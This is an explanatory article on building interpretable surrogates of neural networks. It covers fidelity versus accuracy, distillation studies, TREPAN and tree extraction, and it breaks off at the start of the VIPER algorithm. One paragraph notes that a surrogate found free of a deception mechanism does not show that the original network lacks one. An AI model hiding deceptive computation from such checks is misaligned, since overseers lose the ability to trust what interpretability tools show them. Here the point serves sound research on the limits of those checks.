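# Converting trained neural networks into interpretable surrogate models

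## What a surrogate model is and what it is asked to do

A surrogate model is a simpler model that stands in for all or part of a trained neural network, called the original network. A whole-model surrogate replaces the network's entire input-output function, and a component surrogate replaces only one layer or block. To build a surrogate, researchers usually record the original network's outputs for many inputs, then fit a readable model to them, such as a decision tree, a formula, or a short program. They have done this since the late 1980s, at first under the name "rule extraction". *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) defined the task in a way that still applies: given a trained network and its training data, produce a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions.

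Surrogate models are needed because trained neural networks are hard to read. A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In a dense network, nearly every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and nearly all the weights are nonzero.

At a very small size this causes no trouble. Craven gives the example of a single output unit with five true-or-false inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a constant of −9. The unit switches on when the sum exceeds zero. Three rules match its behavior on all 32 possible inputs. It switches on if x1, x2 and x3 are all true, if x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false, or if x1 and x3 are true and x5 is false. The second rule holds because the sum is already 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, x4 has zero weight, and x3 can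 only increase the sum.

Craven gives three reasons why networks become harder to understand as they grow. First, they have too many weights for a person to take in (he had hundreds or thousands in mind, while current language models have billions). Second, the effect of one input depends on the values of the others, so it can't be determined in isolation. Third, the units in the middle layers, called hidden units, rarely match anything a person has a word for, because each meaningful feature is spread over many units that also help represent other features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes this last problem in current language models, where single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. This is usually called polysemanticity.

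A table of the outputs for every combination of inputs can always describe a network with true-or-false inputs exactly, but with 30 inputs that table has more than a billion rows. So a surrogate has to give something up, normally exactness.

### Fitting to the network instead of the truth

Surrogates are a post-hoc method, which means they explain a network after it has been trained and leave it unchanged. The alternative is to train a readable model from the start, which Burkart and Huber (2020) call ante-hoc in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*. Barez and colleagues expect post-hoc work to stay important in the medium term because the systems that companies deploy are still conventional dense networks.

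Burkart and Huber write the fitting problem as follows. Let *b* be the original network, *w* a candidate surrogate from some readable family *I*, *X* a set of inputs, and *S* a measure of error between two answers. The best surrogate is

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \in I} \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} S(w(x), b(x)).$$

Ordinary supervised learning minimises almost the same expression, with the true answer *y* in place of *b(x)*. True answers are often scarce, but the original network produces an output for any input, so the builder of a surrogate can generate as much training data as the available computing power allows.

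The formula favors simplicity only through the choice of family. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) adds a second term that penalizes size (tree depth, number of rules, number of active concepts). Its multiplier, λ, sets how much fidelity the builder will give up for a shorter description. No single λ is correct, because the choice depends on how much the intended reader can hold in mind.

The set *X* matters as much. If it covers only the neighbourhood of one input, the surrogate is local and can explain the network's decision on that input, but not its decisions on inputs further away. If it represents the whole range of inputs the network will receive, the surrogate is global.

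### Fidelity, accuracy and mechanistic faithfulness

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match those of the original network on a stated set of inputs. Accuracy is how often a model's outputs match the true answers. The two measures can differ. Craven and Shavlik measured both on the same test examples in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, which introduced TREPAN, an early tree-extraction algorithm.

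Suppose a network gets 90 of 100 test cases right on a task with two possible answers. Its surrogate agrees with it on 90 of the 100 cases and disagrees on the other ten. Because there are only two answers, each disagreement either corrects one of the network's errors or introduces a new one. The surrogate's accuracy therefore depends on how many of the ten disagreements fall on cases the network got wrong.

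| Where the ten disagreements fall | Surrogate's accuracy | Network's errors that the surrogate repeats |
|---|---|---|
| All on cases the network gets wrong | 100% | 0 of 10 |
| Nine on cases it gets right, one on a case it gets wrong | 82% | 9 of 10 |
| All on cases the network gets right | 80% | 10 of 10 |

A surrogate with 90% fidelity to this network can therefore have any accuracy from 80% to 100%. More generally, for a two-answer task with network accuracy *p* and fidelity *f*, the surrogate's accuracy lies between |*p* + *f* − 1| and 1 − |*p* − *f*|. The surrogate with perfect accuracy is the least useful of the three for finding the network's mistakes, because it repeats none of them.

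This happened with one of Craven and Shavlik's data sets, which concerns promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. Their networks classified 90.6% of the test examples correctly and the extracted trees 87.6%, but the trees agreed with the networks on only 85.7%. The trees therefore matched the correct labels more often than they matched the networks they were supposed to describe. These figures imply that the trees repeated only about two in five of the networks' errors and made new errors of their own.

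If a network is right 90% of the time, any tree that is also right 90% of the time must agree with it on at least 80% of cases, even if the tree was fitted to the true labels without using the network. A fidelity of 85% on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate has captured anything peculiar to the network.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of language models on yes-or-no reading questions, measuring how strongly each model favoured yes. For one typical pair, Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, one model's score accounted for 66% of the variation in the other's. Among questions with the same true answer, the figure dropped to 42% for one answer and 35% for the other, so much of the apparent agreement came from both models tending to answer correctly.

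A fidelity figure also depends on the inputs used to measure it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes empirical fidelity, which is measured on a finite sample, from functional equivalence, where the surrogate and the network give the same output on every input in the domain. For most conversions, only empirical fidelity is available. If the sample resembles the inputs used to build the surrogate, the figure describes fidelity on distribution. It may be a poor guide to fidelity off distribution, where inputs differ systematically from those used to build the surrogate.

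Mechanistic faithfulness is a stronger property than either. A surrogate has it when its internal steps correspond to those of the original network, so that intervening on matching parts has matching effects. Perfect fidelity on every possible input does not guarantee it. For example, a network and its surrogate might both compute a function that outputs 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network might compute it as "at least one, and not both", and the surrogate as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They agree on all four possible inputs. But switching off the part of the network that detects "both" makes the network output 1 when both inputs are 1, and switching off either of the surrogate's two parts never has that effect. Someone who read the surrogate as an account of how the network works would therefore have the wrong algorithm.

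### Explaining, predicting and replacing

People want surrogates for different reasons, and a good score for one purpose may be irrelevant to another.

Some people want a surrogate that replaces the network. A hospital, for example, might retire its network in favor of a short list of rules that its doctors can check. The surrogate's accuracy on the true answers then matters, as do its speed, its cost and whether the doctors can follow it. Fidelity to the network is useful while building the surrogate but doesn't matter afterward. A surrogate that differs from the network only where the network was wrong is an improvement. A surrogate can also replace the network for only some inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes hybrid systems in which an interpretable model handles one region of the input space and the black box handles the rest.

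Others keep the network in service and want to predict what it will do, perhaps before using it on a new group of customers. They need a surrogate with high fidelity on the inputs the network will receive, which includes reproducing its mistakes. The surrogate's internal logic matters to them only because a surrogate that reasons differently from the network is more likely to give different answers on unfamiliar inputs.

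The most demanding use of a surrogate is explanation, which comes in degrees. Someone may want to know which inputs drive the network's answers. Chlenski and colleagues tested whether models that agree on answers also respond to the same inputs. They deleted the sentences of each prompt one at a time and recorded how far each deletion shifted each model's leaning. Across all pairs of eleven models, one model's leanings explained a median of 72% of the variation in another's, while its shifts explained a median of 45% of the variation in the other's shifts. So models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences. However, their surrogates were other full-sized language models, not simplified ones. The gap also narrowed when they compared only questions with the same true answer, and it reversed where both models were right. The safer conclusion is that a pooled agreement score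 reveals little about the reasons behind the models' answers.

Someone who wants to know how the network computes its answer needs a mechanistically faithful surrogate. In the case that matters most for safety, described by Barez and colleagues, researchers search an interpretable surrogate for a mechanism of deception and find none. They can conclude only that the surrogate lacks such a mechanism. The original network could still have one, because the two could compute the same outputs in different ways.

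Craven adds discovery as a motive that falls between these uses. A scientist who reads a surrogate to learn about DNA, rather than about the network, relies on the surrogate being faithful to the network and on the network being right about DNA. The promoter figures above show some error in both.

### The choices that define a conversion

The builder of a surrogate must decide whether to convert the whole network or only a component. A whole-model surrogate suits networks whose inputs are already meaningful, such as age or blood pressure, because it describes the network's behavior only in terms of those inputs. For a language model, a component surrogate is often more realistic. One common type is the transcoder, a wide, sparsely active component trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input. The rest of the network remains dense and unexplained.

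Surrogates can take several forms. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of tests. An additive model sums one curve per feature, and a reader can plot each curve. A finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, suits networks that read sequences one symbol at a time. Symbolic regression produces an algebraic formula. For some small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, the surrogate can be a program. A sparse network has so few connections that someone can trace them. This last form is close to the result of ordinary pruning, which simplifies a model but keeps it the same type, whereas a surrogate may be a different type of model.

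A surrogate's form limits its fidelity, however much data it is fitted to. For example, no additive model can reproduce the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, because the effect of each input reverses with the value of the other. An additive model can match at most three of the four input combinations.

Methods also differ in how far they look inside the network, which Andrews, Diederich and Tickle called "translucency" and used as one basis for classifying methods in their 1995 *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. Decompositional methods use the network's weights to write rules for each hidden and output unit in terms of the units that feed it, then chain the rules together. In Craven's example, the output is on if h1, h2 or h3 is on, where h1 stands for "x1 and x2", h2 for "x2, x3 and x4", and h3 for "x5". Substitution gives a rule for the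 output in terms of the inputs alone. Pedagogical methods query the network without looking inside it, recording its outputs for a set of inputs and using them to train a readable model. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) credits Craven and Shavlik with introducing this approach in 1994, and TREPAN is an early example.

Reading the weights can save a great deal of work, since the sign of a weight shows which way an input pushes a unit. But methods that read weights rely on assumptions about the network. The classic decompositional methods treat every hidden unit as a switch that is either on or off, and Craven notes that this fits only units whose output levels off at both ends. Most current networks use units with no upper limit, so those methods do not work on them without changes. Query-only methods do not need such assumptions, and they are the only option when a company offers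 its model solely through an interface. The interface still limits what researchers can record. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their comparison because those interfaces do not reveal the probabilities behind an answer.

The old labels do not separate methods cleanly. Thrun's validity interval analysis (1995) tests a rule by using the network's weights to work out the range of values each unit could take, forwards and backwards through the layers. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) nevertheless classifies it as pedagogical, presumably because its rules relate inputs directly to outputs. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) uses a third label, eclectic, for methods that analyse the internals but extract rules of that kind. This label mixes two questions, what access a method needs and what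 level its result describes, which are better considered separately when judging a conversion.

After these choices, the steps follow much the same order for every form of surrogate. The builder queries the network and records its outputs, fits the surrogate to them, and simplifies it by cutting branches, merging states or rounding constants. The builder then tests the surrogate on inputs not used in the fitting and, if the claim concerns mechanism, by intervening on both models. Simplifying changes the surrogate's behaviour, so a fidelity score measured before that step no longer applies. When a surrogate fails its test, the queries are often the cause, because the fitting procedure has no information about regions of the input space they didn't cover.

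## Training a student to copy a network: what to ask and what to match

Fitting a surrogate to the original network's outputs is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher. Most researchers use distillation to make networks smaller and need less computation, not to make them more readable, so the best evidence on how well a student copies its teacher comes from students that are also neural networks. The builder must choose which part of the teacher's output to match and which inputs to query it with.

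### Choosing the targets

The simplest target is the hard label, which is only the teacher's top answer. Any classifier provides it, and any fitting procedure can use it. If a company's interface returns only answers, the builder must use hard labels.

Most classifiers compute a score for each class, called a logit, and then turn the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. These probabilities are called soft labels when a student trains on them. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) use handwritten digits to show what soft labels add. A network might give one image of a 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another image of a 2 the reverse. Both images have the hard label "2", so only the soft labels show which one looks more like a 3. Soft labels also help to locate decision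 boundaries, because an image with high probabilities for several classes probably lies close to a boundary between them (*On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, 2019).

Probabilities as small as one in a million barely affect the student's training error. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits *z* by a temperature τ, usually above 1, before applying softmax:

$$p_k^{\tau}(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/\tau}}$$

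In an example from *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015), a temperature of 3 turns probabilities of roughly 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 into 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. The order stays the same, but the two unlikely classes now carry enough weight to influence the student.

The student uses the same temperature during training and returns to τ = 1 afterward. Its loss on each query, with *T* for teacher and *S* for student, is

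$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T^{\tau}\,\|\,p_S^{\tau}) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(y, p_S), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The first term is the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's. The second is the cross-entropy error on the true label *y*, and α sets its weight. The factor τ² offsets the shrinking of the first term's gradients, which scale as 1/τ². Hinton and colleagues found that a small weight on the true labels improves accuracy. A builder who wants fidelity has less reason to include the true labels, because they pull the student away from the teacher wherever the teacher is wrong.

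At very high temperatures, minimizing this loss amounts to minimizing the squared difference between the two models' logits, after each set is shifted to average zero. Every class then counts equally, however unlikely it is. At lower temperatures, the least likely classes have little effect on the loss, which suits a small student. In experiments by Hinton and colleagues, a student with 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, while students with 300 or more units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8. Readable surrogates are small by design, so a moderate temperature is a sensible starting point.

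Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, tested whether the detail in soft labels matters. They trained students on a tenth of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a teacher trained on all of it. Students trained on the true labels alone reached 35.4% accuracy. Softening those labels evenly across the wrong classes added 0.4 points, while using the teacher's soft labels added 25.5. Nearly all the benefit came from the teacher's particular probabilities. In related experiments, replacing the soft labels with the teacher's hard labels consistently reduced the gain.

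A language model's answer is a whole text, and there are far too many possible texts to record a probability for each. A common shortcut is to sample one text per query and train the student on it. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that this leaves each student's answers less varied than they should be, while separately trained students still differ considerably. Averaging *k* teacher answers per query reduces the noise in proportion to 1/*k*, but requires *k* times as many calls to the teacher.

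A builder with access to the teacher's internals can also match activations, the values that units output in the intermediate layers. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) cites two such methods. FitNets trains the student on "hints" from intermediate layers, and MiniLM trains it on attention patterns, which describe how a transformer moves information between words. Matching activations may also bring the student's outputs closer to the teacher's. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (Yaşar, 2026), a small study of one family of networks, found that image classifiers trained on a teacher's internal features ended up closer to its output probabilities than classifiers trained on its logits. Activation matching requires a student with parts that correspond to the teacher's, so it suits component surrogates and the sparse students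 that researchers tie to a dense model layer by layer, but not decision trees or formulas, which have no layers to match.

### Choosing the queries

The teacher's own training data is the usual starting point, and Hinton and colleagues found that it works well. But a large teacher may have fitted those examples almost perfectly, so its outputs on them can be more confident than its outputs on new inputs.

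In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested how the choice of training images affects a student. They split CIFAR-100's training images in half and trained teachers on one half. They then trained some students on the teachers' outputs for that half and others on the teachers' outputs for the other half. On test images, the second group matched their teachers' predictions more often but were less accurate. Using both halves combined the higher agreement with the higher accuracy, though the best agreement was still only about 85%.

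When real inputs run out, the builder can make synthetic ones. Stanton and colleagues tried several kinds with a teacher that averaged the predictions of five networks. Ordinary flipped and cropped photographs gave 84.5% agreement between student and teacher at a temperature of 4. Blending pairs of photographs gave the best result, 86%. Adding random noise images or unrelated pictures made every measure worse. However, they tested on ordinary photographs, so the results don't show that unusual queries are useless to a builder who needs fidelity on unusual inputs.

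Soft labels can partly make up for missing queries. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student then misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of these errors came from a single constant that was too low, so the student predicted "3" too rarely. After they raised it, the student got 98.6% of the threes right without having trained on any. But they chose the correction using the test set, which a builder unaware of the gap could not have done. When they trained a student only on 7s and 8s, it still got 13.2% of test images wrong after a similar correction.

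A builder can choose new queries during fitting instead of choosing them all in advance. TREPAN does this when a branch of its tree runs short of examples. For text, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) describes a method in which the student writes some of the training texts and the teacher supplies its probabilities for them. In use, a student has to continue from its own mistakes, which it never does in training if it sees only the teacher's writing. Choosing queries during fitting takes more computation, because the builder must keep running the teacher throughout training.

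### How closely students copy their teachers

Stanton and colleagues' paper is the founding study of student fidelity. In their main experiments, they gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy was certain to exist, namely a student with the teacher's weights. They set α to zero so that true labels would not affect training. They measured how often the teacher and student gave the same top answer on test inputs, and the KL divergence between their predictions.

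A small teacher network, trained on only 200 images of handwritten digits, was about 85% accurate. Given enough queries, a student distilled from it matched the teacher's answers more than 99% of the time.

The result was different for ResNet-56, a deeper image network, on CIFAR-100. The researchers added photographs from an image generator to the original training set. As they added more, agreement between student and teacher on test images rose but stayed below 80%, and the student's accuracy fell. The student had started out more accurate than its teacher, so copying it more closely meant reproducing more of its mistakes. When the teacher was an average of three networks, it was much more accurate than the student, and the student's accuracy rose slightly along with agreement.

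They found similar gaps on other data, including film reviews classified as positive or negative (IMDB) and a much larger photograph collection (ImageNet).

| Data | Networks in the teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

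The student in the first row is a less faithful copy than the one-point gap in accuracy suggests. It corrected about 35% of its teacher's errors and made nearly as many new ones. We can calculate how many mistakes the two models shared from the figures in that row because film reviews have just two possible labels.

Even the agreement figures overstate how closely the students copied their teacher. Stanton and colleagues also trained students on another, independently trained teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as the students trained on its answers did. Much of the agreement therefore came from all the models being right about the same inputs.

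Doubling the student's depth, to test whether it lacked capacity, raised its agreement with the teacher by only 2 to 3 points. Changing the queries also helped only slightly. Students often failed to match the teacher even on the queries used to train them. With 50,000 artificial photographs in the training set, agreement on that set was 95%. Rotating, flipping and recoloring the images lowered it to 60%. Yet this last set of queries gave better agreement on test images than some sets that the student had matched more closely. More varied queries specify the teacher's function more fully but make it harder to fit.

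A further experiment suggested that the problem was optimization, the process that searches for good weights. In a smaller ResNet, the student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started students at various points between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students that started a quarter of the way or less ended up as poor copies. Those that started three-eighths of the way or more reached nearly 100% agreement, which showed that a good solution existed but ordinary training did not find it from a random start.

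Not every surrogate has this problem. For example, a linear model fitted by least squares normally has one best solution, which the builder can calculate directly. But most readable surrogates have much less capacity than the original network, a limitation that Stanton and colleagues' student networks did not have.

### What later studies found

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) also found that copies are imperfect, but that students pick up mistakes particular to their own teachers. It examined models that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collider experiments. Distillation reduced the KL divergence from the teacher in all 30 teacher-student pairs, by more than half on average.

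Lanzillotta and colleagues found a closer link between fidelity and accuracy than Stanton and colleagues had. They compared each distilled student with a second student trained on the true labels for the same images, and varied how much of the teacher's data the pair received. The more the distilled student's agreement with the teacher exceeded the second student's, the more its accuracy did too, although no student reached 100% agreement. The two studies are compatible because a student with little data can become much more accurate by copying a teacher that saw far more, but when both have the same data and architecture, copying the teacher more closely may not improve the student's accuracy and may even reduce it.

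For language models the link is weaker. Ramesh and colleagues distilled Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and correlated the students' performance with how often their final answers matched the teacher's. On eight commonsense tasks, the correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none was statistically significant. On six mathematics tasks, all the correlations were negative. The paper's summary describes the mathematics results as insignificant, but its table shows significant correlations on two tasks, −0.63 and −0.37. Student size may explain part of the negative correlations, since larger students agreed with the teacher less often. Word overlap between the students' and teachers' written reasoning did not predict performance either.

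They also added random noise to the teacher's logits before distillation. A moderate amount lowered one student's score by only 3.6%, so a student can do well on a task without learning from the teacher's exact outputs. Heavy noise cut another student's score from 55.9% to 5.9%.

### Comparing the internals

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, studied the internals of GPT2, a 12-layer language model, and DistilGPT2, its 6-layer student. Both models had to continue a number sequence hidden among other words. Haskins and Adams measured each model's margin, the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number shown. They then ablated attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, and recorded how much the margin changed.

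| Role of the attention head | Change in GPT2's margin | Change in DistilGPT2's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Detects earlier mentions of similar items | −28% | no matching head found |
| Detects numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves numbers to the final position | −42% | −73% |
| Helps find the next number | −35% | −78% |

The student kept three of the four roles but depended more heavily on the head that performed each one. It also appeared to merge the work of two of the teacher's later layers into one. This partly fails the definition of mechanistic faithfulness, because intervening on matching parts had effects of different sizes. The percentages exaggerate the difference, though, because the student's margin was smaller to begin with (3.75 against 6.11). Ablating the head that moves numbers reduced the margin by about 2.5 in the teacher and about 2.7 in the student.

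Haskins and Adams also devised an alignment score to automate such comparisons. They match each component of the teacher, *c_T*, to the student component with the most similar activations, *c_S*. They then average over all matched pairs *M*:

$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(c_T,\,c_S)\in M} S(c_T,c_S)\,\bigl(1-|I_T(c_T)-I_S(c_S)|\bigr)$$

*S* is the similarity of the activations, and *I* is the damage from ablating a component, relative to the most damaging ablation in the same model. On the number task, GPT2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.95, with margins 2.2 apart. The language model BERT and its student DistilBERT scored 0.89, although their margins were only 0.9 apart. So the pair with more similar performance had less similar internals. Neither BERT model did well on the task, though, which weakens the comparison. The score is also hard to interpret on its own, because GPT2 and DistilBERT, which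 were never teacher and student, scored 0.77.

### Judging whether the student is a copy

A student's good score is therefore weak evidence that it copied its teacher. In an example Wang gives, from models that analyze computer code, testers rewrote programs without changing what the programs did, then compared how teacher and student responded. They found behavioral discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy-based evaluation had missed.

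A builder should measure agreement with the teacher directly, first on the queries and then on fresh inputs. If agreement is low on the queries, the surrogate is too limited or the fitting procedure has failed, and adding queries may make the fit harder. If agreement is high on the queries but low on fresh inputs, the builder needs more or different queries. If agreement is high on both, a useful further check is to fit a second surrogate in the same way to an independently trained network or to the true labels. If the second surrogate agrees with the original network as often as the first does, the agreement is no evidence that the first captured anything specific to that network.

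## Extracting decision trees and rules

The tests in a decision tree are called splits, and each path through them ends at a leaf, which holds an answer. Each path can be read as a rule, with its tests as the conditions and the leaf's answer as the conclusion. Ordinary tree-learning programs, such as C4.5 and CART, choose the split that best separates the classes, divide the training examples between the two branches, and repeat the process on each branch. They soon run short of examples. If 1,000 examples divide evenly at every split, each branch has only about 31 after five splits, which is too few to choose a sixth reliably. When the tree is meant to copy a network, the builder can avoid this shortage by generating as many new inputs as needed and labeling them with the network.

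### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik designed TREPAN to exploit this advantage. The algorithm first runs the network on the examples it was trained on and replaces their true labels with the network's predictions, including the incorrect ones.

Before choosing a split at a node of the tree, TREPAN counts the examples that have reached it. If there are fewer than a set minimum (1,000 in the original experiments), TREPAN creates new inputs and has the network label them. Each new input must pass the same tests as any real example that reaches the node. At a node for patients over 50, for instance, TREPAN draws an age above 50 and then a value for every other feature. It draws these values from each feature's marginal distribution, which is how often each value occurs in the training data regardless of the other features.

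This shortcut can produce unrealistic inputs. A hospital's records may include many 80-year-olds and many pregnant patients, and drawing each feature separately can combine the two. The tree may then use splits to capture how the network treats patients who don't exist. In his thesis, Craven partly fixes this by recalculating the feature distributions at a lower node from the training examples that reach it, whenever the new distributions differ significantly from those higher in the tree. Once the tree has split on age, few of the older patients generated will be pregnant. But features that the tree hasn't split on can still combine in impossible ways.

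TREPAN's splits can test several features at once. An m-of-n split checks whether at least *m* of *n* conditions hold, such as two of "smoker", "high blood pressure" and "chest pain". A tree with one feature per split needs five splits to express that test. To build an m-of-n split, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others, either keeping *m* the same or raising it by one, as long as each change helps the split separate the network's answers better. It never uses a feature in two m-of-n splits on the same path, because finding inputs that satisfy both could become a hard search problem.

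Most tree-learning programs finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead expands whichever node has the highest value of

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

where reach is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at node *n*, and fidelity is how often the tree agrees with the network on those inputs. The product estimates the share of all inputs on which the tree disagrees with the network at that node. A node with reach 0.4 and fidelity 0.9 scores 0.04, so TREPAN first expands a node with reach 0.1 and fidelity 0.5, which scores 0.05. The busier node handles four times as many inputs, but the tree already gets most of them right. This order matters because the builder usually stops the tree early to keep it readable.

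TREPAN makes a node a leaf when there is high confidence that the network gives nearly all inputs there the same answer. In Craven's version, this takes $z^2(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ examples, all with the same answer. For 95% confidence that at least 95% of inputs share the answer, *z* is 1.645 and ε is 0.05, so 52 examples are enough. The tree also stops growing when it reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes (nodes that hold a split), the number in a full tree with four levels of splits.

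### What TREPAN's trees captured

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four binary classification tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognizing promoters in DNA, recognizing protein-coding regions of DNA, and identifying the party of members of Congress from their votes. The shares of repeated errors in the table can be calculated from the accuracy and fidelity figures.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Network's errors that the tree repeats | Splits in TREPAN's tree |
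|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | about 90% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | about 40% | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | about 58% | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | about 83% | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those C4.5 learned directly from the data, though the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. They could also be much smaller than C4.5's, which averaged 155 splits on protein coding. But TREPAN's trees varied more in how well they copied their networks than their fidelity suggests. The heart disease and protein coding trees had similar fidelity, but the heart disease tree repeated nine in ten of its network's errors and the protein coding tree fewer than six in ten, so the heart disease tree is a far more reliable guide to when its network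 is wrong.

In later experiments, Craven raised the minimum number of examples per split to 10,000 and the size limit to 31 internal nodes. Fidelity rose on all four tasks, to 96.0% for heart disease and 89.1% for promoters. The trees still averaged only 9 to 12 splits, but the splits became longer. The average promoter tree grew from 23.8 conditions to 105.5, or about nine per split. Writing a single 5-of-9 test as ordinary rules requires 126 combinations of conditions. Limiting the number of splits doesn't guarantee that a person can read the tree, so a builder should also limit the number of conditions.

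Craven also applied TREPAN to two networks that other researchers had trained for their own purposes. One predicted movements in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. With only one split, the tree reached nearly 80% fidelity to the network's predictions of whether the rate would rise or fall, and further splits hardly helped. Many of the network's predictions were close to zero, so small changes in the input could turn a predicted rise into a predicted fall.

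The other network controlled elevators in a simulated building, choosing whether each car should stop or continue. A tree with only four splits chose the same action in 89% to 92% of situations, depending on the traffic. Most disagreements occurred where the network gave the two actions almost equal ratings. Plain fidelity counts those disagreements as heavily as serious ones. Craven suggests adding a third answer, "either", for such cases.

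### Drawing more realistic inputs

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) uses a richer model of the inputs, a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training data. The mixture describes the data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Features vary independently within each cluster, but differences between clusters capture some of the relationship between features. For example, one cluster might contain young patients with low blood pressure and another older patients with high blood pressure.

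To choose a split, the algorithm draws a fixed number of new inputs that satisfy the path's tests. It cuts off each bell curve at the path's thresholds and samples from what remains. An older method, born-again trees, samples from the whole distribution and discards inputs that don't reach the node. If only one input in 1,000 reaches a node, that method needs about 1,000 draws for each input it keeps.

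Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples per split grows, the extracted tree approaches the one their procedure would build with unlimited samples. The tree's limited size still restricts its fidelity to the original model, however many samples are used.

To measure how much the tree changes from one extraction to the next, they also extracted ten trees from the same random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and compared the splits at corresponding positions. With 2,000 samples per split, 52% of the splits matched, and with 20,000 samples, 67% did. For born-again trees, the figures were 22% and 25%. Even with 20,000 samples, a third of the splits in the non-born-again trees depended on which samples the algorithm drew. A builder should therefore extract several trees and give little weight to a split that appears in only one.

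The new samples improved fidelity over CART in all twelve additional comparisons, though often only slightly. In the six classification comparisons, the researchers treated the original model's answers as the truth and scored each tree with F1, which combines the share of positive cases the tree finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. The score rose from 0.949 to 0.956 for a neural network that classified breast tumors, and from 0.964 to 0.997 for one that classified skin diseases.

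Bastani and colleagues then tested whether people could use the trees, with 46 graduate students who had studied machine learning. For one question, the students had to work out which parts of a diabetes model applied to patients taking arthritis medication. 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with a rule list, in which each rule applies only if no earlier rule does. The tree was larger than the rule list, so a smaller surrogate isn't always easier to understand.

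The diabetes tree classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor, who might have started preventive treatment. A hospital that relied on the model might therefore withhold preventive care from patients who need it. The researchers confirmed that the original forest had the same flaw, so it was not introduced by the tree. However, the forest was a weak classifier, with an F1 of 0.24 against the true labels.

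### Copying a policy

Trees can also copy policies, which choose an action for each state of an environment, such as how far to turn the steering wheel given a car's position on the road. Policies are harder to copy than classifiers because each action affects which states come next. If a network always keeps a car near the middle of its lane, a record of its driving contains almost no examples near the edge. A tree trained on that record may make a small error, drift toward the edge, and then make larger errors because it had almost no training examples there.

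If a tree chooses a different action from the network in just 1% of states, and its errors are independent, it will depart from the network at least once in about 87% of 200-step runs. High fidelity on states that the network visited is therefore weak evidence of how the tree will act when it is in control. Craven's elevator results have this limitation, because he recorded the test states while the network was controlling the elevators.

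The usual solution is an algorithm called DAgger. As *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains, it repeatedly runs the current copy, records the states it visits, and retrains it on all the states so far. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) adapts this approach to decision trees in an algorithm called VIPER, which works as follows:

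1. Run the network in its environment and record the states. In later rounds, run the latest tree instead.
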